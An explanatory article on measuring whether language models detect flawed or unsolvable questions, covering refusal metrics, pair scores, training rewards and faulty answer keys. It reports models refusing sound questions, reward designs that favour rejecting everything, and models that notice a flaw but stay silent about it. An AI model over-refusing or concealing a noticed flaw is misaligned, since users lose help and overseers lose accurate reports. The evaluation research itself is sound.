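The column for sound questions gives a way to estimate *g* without reading any reasons. Suppose that refusals unrelated to a flaw are equally common on both kinds of question. If a model refuses a share *U* of the flawed questions and *S* of the sound ones, the share of its refusals that the flaws account for is

$$\frac{U - S}{U}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B this is 73%, far above the 5% of its refusals that came with a correct reason under the ordinary prompt and close to the 80% that did when it was given examples. For DeepSeek-R1 it is 84%, compared with 89% based on its stated reasons. Qwen2.5 3B refused sound questions twice as often as flawed ones, so an evaluator can learn nothing about flaws from its refusals.

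This estimate shows only that something about the flawed questions sets off refusals, and that could be odd wording instead of the missing fact. Liang and colleagues measured refusals and explanations separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for refusing a flawed question and another 0.7 for explaining the flaw correctly. Trained on this reward alone, the model refused 65.1% of the flawed questions and 12.5% of the sound ones, but explained the flaw in only 8.5% of the flawed ones. When the researchers first showed it written examples of good explanations, it refused 68.1% of the flawed questions and 20.4% of the sound ones, and explained the flaw in 55.1% of the flawed ones. The model trained on the reward alone was therefore better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, with a gap in refusal rates of 52.6 percentage points compared with 47.7, even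 though it rarely explained the flaw.

The choice of judge can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Liang and colleagues used a small, strict judge during training and OpenAI's o4-mini for the final scores. On 174 explanations of flawed mathematics problems, the small judge accepted 61 and o4-mini accepted 153, so *g* for the same replies is either 35% or 88%. On a broader set of 821 explanations, the judges' acceptance rates were closer, at 68% and 78%. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, which may also favour replies worded like a DeepSeek model's.

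### Blaming the question

A model may label a problem unsolvable only because it can't solve it. ReliableMath guards against this by distinguishing "unsolvable" from "I don't know", and Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, UA-Bench, around a similar distinction.

It combines flawed questions with sound ones that are very hard, such as olympiad problems and research questions that normally need a web search. A model that doesn't answer has to label the cause as either the question ("data uncertain") or itself ("model uncertain"). Ren and colleagues count "model uncertain" as the right label for any sound question the model failed to answer correctly.

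Their score for "data uncertain" combines two shares. Let *h* be the share of flawed questions that the model labels correctly, and *b* the share of its failures on sound questions for which it wrongly blames the question. Precision is *h*/(*h* + *b*) and recall is *h*, so the combined score, known as F1, simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1 + h + b}$$

A program that labels every question as flawed has *h* = *b* = 1 and scores 66.7 out of 100. On the reasoning tasks, seven of the eight models that ran in thinking mode scored less than that. The exception was Qwen3-235B, the model that scored 0.0 on recognizing its own limits. Its score of 68.1 is consistent with labeling 52% of the flawed questions as flawed and none of the sound ones, but also with labeling all of the flawed questions as flawed along with 94% of the sound ones it failed to solve.

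GPT-5 mini is a clearer case. It scored 89.5 on "model uncertain", which by the same formula means it acknowledged at least 81% of its failures and attributed at most 19% to the question.

A model can score low on "model uncertain" without attributing its uncertainty to the question, for example by confidently giving a wrong number for an olympiad problem. Still, asking for the source of the uncertainty seems to do little harm. On one set of hard research questions, Ren and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed a plain "I don't know" with one that required the source of the uncertainty. The total number of refusals hardly changed for the two models they examined.

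### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, differ when the prompt is flawed. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* did this for 11 models, using pairs of answerable and impossible prompts in mathematics and programming. The impossible prompts break a formal rule, as in cot(−540°), which is undefined. The researchers removed the patterns that answerable prompts have in common, then subtracted the average hidden state for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones to get a direction in the space of hidden states. Using a score based on this direction, they could compare one prompt of each kind and identify the impossible one about 94% of the time, before the model began to answer.

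They built a second direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, following earlier work on how models refuse dangerous instructions. To compare the directions *u* and *v*, they used the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The average cosine between the directions was 0.087, where 1 would mean they are the same and 0 that they are perpendicular. A model can therefore carry a usable signal that a question is impossible without triggering the mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests. Almost no replies to the impossible prompts consisted only of a refusal.

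This is good evidence that a policy refusal does not indicate whether the model saw a flaw. It is weaker evidence about "I don't know", which may depend on a different mechanism. The researchers also derived a third direction from the difference between replies that acknowledged the impossibility and replies that just gave an answer. Its average cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.40, a partial match.

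The model may not use a signal that researchers can read, so they also added the impossibility direction to its hidden states during generation. At the strongest setting, Mistral-7B treated 35% of the sound programming prompts as invalid, although it had handled them normally before. Adding random directions had almost no effect. The signal can therefore influence behaviour, but in ordinary use it is often too weak to do so.

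Liu and colleagues reached a similar view by interrupting models as they reasoned. They took attempts that had ended in an invented answer or had run past the length limit, stopped them at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run too long, the model answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But this request tells the model that the question is unanswerable, so a model that hadn't suspected a flaw could still work out what it was.

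### Models that notice the flaw and answer anyway

A model can also detect a flaw without refusing to answer. In an October 2026 study, Yang and Wang measured both detection and refusal on the same 30 pairs of engineering problems, six from each of five families. Each pair has a sound version and a flawed one that differs in a single value or assumption. In the flawed versions, a load exceeds what a beam can carry, a gauge reading contradicts the other data, a strip is too shallow to snap as described, a disk spins beyond its bursting speed, or a joint described as tight must already have come loose.

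Two independent numerical methods had to agree to within one part in a million on every answer. A separate engineering simulator, OpenSees, also confirmed every flaw in three of the families. The prompt gave no warning of the flaws, and the model had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". AI raters then labelled whether each reply identified the planted flaw. They weren't shown which model had written it.

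| Model | Sound versions solved (of 30) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Planted flaw identified, whatever the status (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 |

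The number of problems a model rejects can understate or overstate how many flaws it detects. Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra both identified every flaw, but Opus 5 rejected seven fewer problems. Gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 problems without identifying any flaws, so its *g* is zero. For the other 13 models together, *g* is 99%.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 stated the flaw in all 12 problems they failed to reject, usually while solving a corrected version. But eight of those 12 involved a faulty gauge reading. On a simpler set of 20 flawed problems, the same three models failed to reject a problem 23 times between them and stated the flaw in only 11 of those cases, so recent models do sometimes miss a flaw altogether.

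In 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the gauge problem that Fable 5.1 solved by setting the reading aside, Sonnet 5 took the same reading as confirmation that the end of the beam hadn't lifted. A grader looking for any mention of the gauge would have credited Sonnet 5 with noticing the flaw.

### Changing the status field

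Yang and Wang later gave four of the models a different set of statuses. Instead of "cannot solve", a model could choose "flawed", name the type of defect and give a reason. The prompt still didn't tell it to check for flaws. For comparison, they reran the ordinary version over the same period. Because of a usage limit, Sonnet 5 had results from both versions for only 16 pairs.

| Model | Flawed versions rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Sound versions solved | Sound versions rejected |
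|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

Better reporting could explain most of the change for Opus 5, since it had identified all 30 flaws in the first round. The label "flawed" may also describe a problem better than "cannot solve" when the model has solved a corrected version of it.

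That explanation doesn't work for Opus 4.8, which had identified only 15. With the new field it rejected all 30, so the field probably made it check more carefully. A list of defect types strongly suggests that defects exist. But three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the field.

An earlier trial on nine pairs tested the hint directly. Five Anthropic models had rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems under the ordinary prompt. They rejected 43 when Yang and Wang only added an instruction to check the problem, and also 43 when the only change was to the status field. The runs took place at different times, and Opus 5's results vary a lot between runs, so the two effects may not be equal. Either way, a rejection rate measured with one set of statuses is weak evidence of how many flaws the model could find with another.

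### p-pass@k and the reading of reasoning text

Some evaluators try to separate noticing from answering by grading the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* does this for solvable altered questions with a score called p-pass@k, where the "p" stands for perception. A judge model reads the start of the reasoning and decides whether it took in the altered conditions. The score is the accuracy on the attempts that did. For a single attempt per question (*k* = 1),

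$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_i p_i c_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if attempt *i* took in the conditions and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if its answer was right. Suppose a model tries the 4-box question ten times. In six attempts it notes that there are 4 boxes, and three of those end in 42. In the other four it assumes 3 boxes and answers 30. Its ordinary pass@1 is 30%, but its p-pass@1 is 50%. The difference separates misreading the question from reading it correctly and still going wrong.

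The same idea works for unsolvable questions if *p<sub>i</sub>* records whether the model identified the flaw and *c<sub>i</sub>* records whether it rejected the problem. In the first round of the engineering study, the scores are 100% for GPT-6-Astra, 77% for Opus 5 and 47% for Opus 4.8. Gpt-oss-120b has no attempts to count, so the formula sets its score to zero.

Because p-pass@1 drops every attempt that fails the perception check, it can reverse a ranking. On altered logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode beat o4-mini on pass@1, 37% to 30%, but o4-mini led on p-pass@1, 56% to 38%. The judge found that o4-mini perceived the conditions in only 40% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Qwen3-32B. Those 40% may well have been on easier puzzles, so we can't infer much from the 56% about how o4-mini would do on the rest.

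The judge also seems to miss many attempts in which the model did take in the conditions. On the original, unaltered competition problems, it marked Qwen3-32B as having taken in the conditions in 86.8% of attempts, and 75.4% of those were right. That accounts for correct answers in 65.4% of all attempts, but the model was right in 72.8%. The other 7.4 points must come from the 13.2% of attempts marked as not having taken in the conditions, so the model solved more than half of them. Few people could solve a hard competition problem without taking in its conditions, so the judge was probably wrong about most of these attempts. One likely cause is that the judge is given only the first 15 paragraphs. The researchers chose that limit because longer texts made the judge less reliable, but a model that returns to a condition in paragraph 20 gets no credit for it.

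Counting mentions of the flaw can overstate how often a model recognized it. Reasoning models raise many doubts and drop most of them, so "maybe a number is missing" may be a passing thought. When Opus 5 rejected far fewer problems in its later run, Yang and Wang couldn't tell from a keyword search whether it had still noticed the flaws, because for two of the families the same words also appeared in its replies to the sound versions. Anyone who grades reasoning text therefore needs to grade it for the sound versions too, to see how often the judge finds a flaw that isn't there.

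### Grading the verdict, the reason and the reasoning separately

Researchers could settle whether a given model's refusals show that it detected the flaw by grading three things on the same items: the final verdict, the reason given to the user and the reasoning before it. Each grader should see only the part being graded, along with the question and its known flaw. Otherwise, a grader who sees "cannot solve" at the end may take vague reasoning as evidence that the model detected the flaw.

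| Reasoning identifies the flaw | Stated reason is correct | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rejects | The model found the flaw and reported it |
| Yes | Yes | "Solved" | It solved a corrected problem and told the reader |
| Yes | No | "Solved" | It noticed the flaw and kept quiet about it |
| Yes | No | Rejects | It found the flaw but gave a bare refusal |
| No | Yes | Rejects | It found the flaw without writing it down earlier, or worked out a reason after refusing |
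| No | No | Rejects | It refused for some other reason |

Liu and colleagues used a similar design, but they prompted the models for explanations during the reasoning instead of grading what the models had written. They did this only on flawed questions.

The test should use the ordinary prompt first. If the model refuses without giving a reason, the evaluator can then ask why, and do the same when the model refuses a sound problem. A model that invents a flaw in the sound problem just as readily probably didn't find the real one in the flawed problem.

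If *g* is near 90%, about 140 graded refusals are enough to estimate it to within five points. If the estimate is that high for every model being compared, an evaluator can credit later refusals without grading each reason, as long as the prompt and the status options stay the same.

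## Does the score reward a model that rejects everything?

A program that always prints "unsolvable" would score 100% on both pass rate and accuracy if the test contained only unsolvable questions. It would pass every question because "unsolvable" is never the original answer, and its accuracy would be perfect because the key lists "unsolvable" for every question. Neither score would show that the program also rejects the solvable version, in which Maya buys 3 boxes.

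Some real tests have this design. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions without the evidence needed to answer them, and a reply counts as correct if it begins with "ABSTAIN". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 100% when the prompt included an instruction about abstaining. On a separate 50-question test, the instruction also led both models to abstain on 10% of the answerable questions. The 100-question test could not detect this problem because it had no answerable questions.

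### One hundred twin pairs

Adding the solvable twin of each question fixes much of the problem. Suppose a test has 100 twin pairs like the 3-box and "some boxes" versions of the pencil problem. The pair score is the share of pairs in which both responses are right.

| | Unsolvable half | Solvable half | Average | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Solves every solvable question, never rejects | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
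| Rejects half of all questions at random, solves the rest where possible | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Gets 80% of each half right | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% to 80% |

The first three programs all average 50%, but none of them can tell a flawed question from a sound one. The first two get no pairs right because each always fails one question in the pair. The third rejects a random share *q* of the questions and gets some pairs right by luck. Its pair score is *q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 25%. A strong solver's pair score is therefore evidence that it can tell the two kinds of question apart only if the score is above 25%.

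The last row has a range because the pair score depends on where the errors fall. If the model fails both halves of the same 20 pairs, it gets 80 pairs right. If its errors fall in 40 different pairs, it gets 60. In general, if *S* is the share of solvable questions a model solves and *U* the share of unsolvable ones it rejects, the pair score *D* satisfies

$$\max(0,\; S + U - 1) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(S, U)$$

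The average over all questions also depends on the share *m* that are unsolvable. It equals *mU* + (1 − *m*)*S*, which is *m* for the program that rejects everything. Writing four unsolvable versions of each solvable question instead of one raises that program's average from 50% to 80%. Its pair score stays at zero because every pair still requires a right answer to the solvable version. On ReliableMath, where most problems are unsolvable, a simple average would give the program 78%, but Xue and colleagues weight the solvable and unsolvable sets equally, which gives it 50%.

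### Dual accuracy for questions about images

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair score as its main measure and calls it dual accuracy. The benchmark has 2,095 unsolvable multiple-choice questions about pictures, each with a solvable counterpart. In 820 of the unsolvable questions, the right option is missing. In 919, the options belong to another question, so a question about the weather might offer "father and daughter" and "mother and son". In the other 356, the picture is unrelated to the question.

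The researchers asked each question several times with the options in a different order, and a model had to answer correctly every time to get credit. They tried three prompts: one with no hint, one with an extra option such as "None of the above", and one with an instruction to give such an answer if no option fitted. They used the same hints with the solvable questions, so a model that gave this answer too often would lose points on those questions.

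High scores on ordinary questions did not guarantee high dual accuracy. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered 86.0% of the ordinary questions correctly under the original benchmark's prompt. Without a hint, however, it got both halves right in only 4.5% of the missing-option pairs. GPT-4o scored 83.2% and 45.6% on the same two measures.

Dual accuracy can also fall when detection improves. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answers raised the share of mismatched pictures it rejected from 90.2% to 96.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the solvable versions from 73.6% to 61.8%. Its dual accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.9%. On the mismatched pictures alone, the change would have looked like an improvement.

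*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a related score for AI agents. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The conditioned abstention rate, *D*/*S* in the notation above, is the share of correct abstentions among pairs where the agent completed the first task. It separates restraint from general ability, but an agent that completed only 2 of 100 tasks and declined the twins of those two would score 100%. An agent that declined everything would have no score, because *S* would be zero.

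### Precision, recall and F1 for rejection

Many benchmarks don't have twin pairs and instead treat rejection as a detection problem. Recall is the share of unsolvable questions that the model rejects, which is *U*. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right. If the model also rejects a share *F* of the solvable questions, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{mU}{mU + (1-m)F}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

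A program that rejects everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of *m*, the share of questions that are unsolvable, so its F1 is 2*m*/(1 + *m*). This is 67% on a balanced test, the same as UA-Bench's score, and 89% when four fifths of the questions are unsolvable. F1 counts false rejections, but they lower it only slightly when few questions are solvable.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) takes questions that come with a reference text and edits the question or the text in 176 ways. The edits introduce six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each kind comes in three strengths. The weakest edits leave the question answerable, so they test for over-rejection, while the model should refuse at the other two strengths.

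The single-document version has 536 answerable questions and 1,064 unanswerable ones. Muhamed and colleagues report how often each model refused answerable questions and how often it answered unanswerable ones. The F1 scores below follow from those rates, first with the benchmark's own mix of questions and then with equal numbers of each kind.

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered | F1, benchmark's mix | F1, balanced mix |
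|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 84% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 84% | 80% |

On the benchmark's mix of answerable and unsolvable questions, GPT-4o and o4-mini have almost the same F1, although GPT-4o refuses more than three times as many answerable questions as o4-mini. GPT-4o's F1 is also only four points higher than that of the program that refuses everything. On a balanced mix, o4-mini's F1 is six points higher than GPT-4o's.

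Muhamed and colleagues reduce the reward for blind refusal by requiring a reason. A model must choose a code for the kind of flaw, and only refusals with the right code count toward refusal accuracy. A program that always gave the same code would score at most 18%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the single-document version, 73.0%. On a harder version with ten passages per question, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

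### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models. They made recall their main measure because precision was close to 1 on most datasets, meaning that the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

Other results cast some doubt on that. In a UK government reimplementation of the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.657, which matches the paper's average of 0.66, but its precision was only 0.542 and its F1 was 0.594. A program that always abstained would have a higher F1 if more than 42% of the questions called for abstention. The run used a smaller sample and a slightly different set of datasets, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If precision really is that low, scoring by recall alone favors models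 that abstain too readily.

The judge could also have affected both measures. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses, but its prompt included whether each question called for abstention. This information may have influenced its judgments in unclear cases, even though the prompt included a warning that it could be wrong.

The paper's best-known finding concerns models trained to reason. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they came from:

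| | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, the same model trained to reason | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, the same model trained to reason | 0.81 | 0.46 |

The paper reports an average drop of 24 percentage points, which it writes as 24%. The two reasoning models would rank ahead of their originals on accuracy alone but far behind them on recall alone. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

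Later results on reasoning are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models abstain from unsuitable instructions to robots. In that test, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, can partly undo the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or rested on a false assumption. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without lowering precision much. The researchers doubt that the prompt improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

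### Models from 2026

In newer models, detecting a missing answer is still very different from abstaining regardless of the options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with another wrong option in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the right answer was there and on 74.1% when it wasn't. On the second set alone, it would look like the best of the eight at detecting a missing answer, but it abstained on most questions in both sets.

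ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, by contrast, abstained on only 0.2% of the questions that had a right answer. Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some of Astra's abstentions may have been sensible, because there is good reason not to guess when a model lacks the specialized knowledge to answer.

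Claude Opus 5.5 was more selective in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which gave agents scientific data to analyse and offered "insufficient data" as an answer. It never chose that answer with the original data, but chose it 59% of the time when the researchers withdrew the data and only 6% of the time when they changed the data to support a different answer. With the data withdrawn, Opus 5.5 still gave the answer in the original key 85% of the time when "insufficient data" was not an option, and 37% of the time when it was.

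### When the score becomes a training reward

If a training reward has the same weakness as the scores above, a model earns more by rejecting everything. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* analyses this for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn the most. The model earns 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or calling an unsolvable one "unsolvable", 0 for a wrong answer, and ρ for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The researchers set ρ at −0.5.

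The break-even point works as it did for the Reaction Score, which gives 0.75 to a program that rejects everything and corresponds to ρ = +0.5. If *p* is the chance that a problem is unsolvable and ε the chance that the model would solve it if it were solvable, attempting it is better when

$$p < \frac{\varepsilon - \rho}{1 + \varepsilon - \rho}$$

With no penalty, a weak model (ε = 0.1) should attempt a problem only if the chance of a flaw is below 9%. With a penalty of ρ = −0.5, that limit rises to 37.5%.

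The researchers trained models on logic puzzles and competition mathematics and reported *S* and *U* separately. They also trained versions without the unsolvable problems, without the penalty for false claims of unsolvability, or without either. Each cell below gives *S*, then *U*.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 | 15.9 / 34.6 |
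| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 | 39.6 / 4.1 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 | not reported |
| Both kinds of problem, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 | not reported |
| Both kinds of problem, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 | 40.1 / 46.3 |

Llama's detection fell from 34.6% to 4.1% when it trained on solvable problems without the penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the fall. The same training raised detection in both Qwen models. The penalty did cause Qwen3-1.7B's detection to fall to nearly the same level, from 68.8% to 4.2%, when the researchers added it to solvable-only training. Answering "unsolvable" could then only lose points, so the model learned to stop doing it.

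Llama's detection recovered to 46.3% with both unsolvable problems and the penalty. There are no Llama results with unsolvable problems alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

None of these runs produced a model that rejected everything. With unsolvable problems and no penalty, Qwen3-4B still solved 60.6% of the solvable problems, and its average of *S* and *U* was slightly higher than with the penalty (72.7 against 72.0). The penalty shifted the balance towards solving, but making it harsher had little further benefit. In a shorter run, changing ρ from −0.5 to −2 raised *S* by 0.9 points and lowered *U* by 6.4.

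Reporting the detection and solving rates separately also shows differences that can't be seen from a detection score alone. After its full training, Qwen3-1.7B detected 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones. The average of its two rates, 47.6, is slightly below the 50 that a program would get by rejecting every maze. Across all the tasks, the fully trained Qwen3-4B detected more of the unsolvable problems than Gemini 3 (87.5% against 84.1%) but solved fewer of the solvable ones (69.4% against 97.4%).

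### What the pair score hides

Evaluators who prefer separate scores agree that a test needs solvable questions, but they object to combining the two halves into one number. Two models in the image benchmark had the same dual accuracy, 36.7%, on questions with options from another question. LLaVA-NeXT-13B reached it by reflecting on its answers, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B by reasoning step by step. Their scores on the two halves give the full breakdown:

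| | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves right | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Only the solvable half right | 25.9% | 37.0% |
| Only the unsolvable half right | 19.1% | 9.0% |
| Neither half right | 18.3% | 17.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision more often failed by accepting the irrelevant options, and LLaVA-NeXT by getting the solvable question wrong. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each model, but the pair score doesn't show which problem a model has.

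A model can also get a low pair score without over-rejecting. If it recognizes every flaw but solves only a tenth of the sound problems, it can't score above 10%, even if it never rejects a sound problem. To measure over-rejection, an evaluator has to count the sound problems the model rejects separately from those it tries and gets wrong. In the engineering study, that count revealed over-rejection by gpt-oss-120b, which rejected more sound problems than flawed ones.

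The acceptable amount of over-rejection depends on how the model is used. Suppose a textbook editor is checking 1,000 problems, 20 of which are flawed. One model detects 95% of the flawed problems and rejects 20% of the sound ones, while another detects 75% and rejects 2%.

| | Flawed problems flagged | Sound problems flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 19 | 196 | 9% |
| Second model | 15 | about 20 | 43% |

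The editor may prefer the first model, because a printed flaw could confuse thousands of pupils, while checking 196 sound problems is only tedious. A pupil doing homework would be better off with the second, because the first would call one in five sound problems unsolvable. On a balanced test, the two models would have a precision of 83% and 97%. Quoting those figures would make both look far more reliable than they are when flaws are rare.

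The published version of *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* describes the drawbacks of better detection as "minor and acceptable". Whether they are acceptable is up to the user, who needs the over-rejection rate to decide.

Changing the penalty for errors can change how models rank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight older models on SimpleQA, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. With a penalty of 1 for each error, o1-preview ranked first among the models. With a penalty of 2, it fell to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which left 75% of the questions unanswered, ranked first. The table also includes a program that always abstains, and its score of zero is higher than all eight models' scores under both penalties. The score is right to rank this program first for someone to whom errors really are as harmful as the penalties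 assume.

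## Is the question really unsolvable, and could the model say so?

Penalizing a model for calling a problem unsolvable is fair only if the problem can be solved. Evaluators sometimes mark an impossible problem as solvable, and then the model loses points for correctly objecting. Suppose a test has 200 problems that the key marks as solvable, but 10 of them are impossible. A model that solves the other 190 and objects to these 10 gets an accuracy of 95% and seems to wrongly reject 5% of the solvable problems. A model that also solves the 190 but repeats the wrong published answers to the 10 scores higher.

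The model also needs a way to give the right response. If the grader accepts only a number, a response such as "the problem does not say how many boxes she bought" gets no credit, even if the answer key marks the question as unsolvable.

### The River Crossing dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. The boat can't cross empty, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to almost zero, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' reasoning doesn't generalize beyond a certain complexity.

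The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and these have no solution. The rule appears in a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. A boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across. With room for two or three, the puzzle has a solution only if

$$N \le 2k - 1$$

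The limit is therefore three pairs for a two-person boat and five pairs for a three-person boat.

A program marked each response by searching it for a list of moves and running the list through a simulator, which checked that every move was legal and that everyone reached the far bank. The prompt said that the solution "must be a list of boat moves" and asked how the group should cross. A model that replied "this is impossible" without a list scored zero. The puzzle has no solution with six pairs and three seats, so accuracy had to fall to zero there regardless of the models' ability.

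*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the researchers had counted these impossible puzzles as failures of reasoning. It also said that models had received zeros for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but it showed no River Crossing replies in which a model had done so. Lawrence Chan raised the same objection to the puzzles in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, and added that evaluators should read their data before looking for a deep explanation of a bad score.

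The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, replied that the comment was an error-ridden joke and that Apple's conclusion still looked basically correct. Lawsen did say he had meant it as a joke, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but the six-pair puzzle is still impossible. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote in a footnote that some of the flaws the comment raised were legitimate concerns, although they too saw accuracy fall as their tasks became more tedious.

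The Apple researchers have since revised their paper, and River Crossing now stops at five pairs. Much of their evidence still holds, because the impossible puzzles can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking failed with three pairs. That puzzle takes 11 moves, and the model made its first mistake after only about four. The same model was almost perfect on a 31-move version of Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs.

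Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with solvable puzzles only, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, and reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. They concluded that the original failures were due to the unsolvable puzzles. That conclusion is too strong, because the original models had also failed on small solvable puzzles that Gemini 2.5 Pro found easy, so at least part of the improvement probably came from using a different model. The 100-pair result is also less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but only repeats the same two steps.

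A quick computer search would have caught the mistake. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat can be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 arrangements to check. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes this kind of analysis for a new set of River Crossing puzzles, and the analysis gave the same limits of three and five pairs.

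### Unsolved problems need a date

Some answer keys become wrong a few years after the evaluator writes them. Noever and McKee (2024), in *The Impossible Test*, collected 675 problems that nobody could solve at the time and counted "I don't know" as the only correct answer. In the multiple-choice version, the other options were false statements written by a language model. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing "I don't know" 68.6% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 23.1% of the time.

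The questions came from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, including the list for mathematics. One of the most famous unsolved problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Any 2024 test that lists "I don't know" as the right answer to the hypothesis now has an incorrect answer key.

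One outdated question among 675 changes a score by only 0.15 percentage points. But these errors all count against the models with the most recent knowledge, and they add up as people and machines solve more of the problems. The rule is harshest on a model that solves one of the problems itself, because it counts any answer as made up. A correct proof would get the same zero as an invented one, even though Noever and McKee hoped their list would one day prompt solutions.

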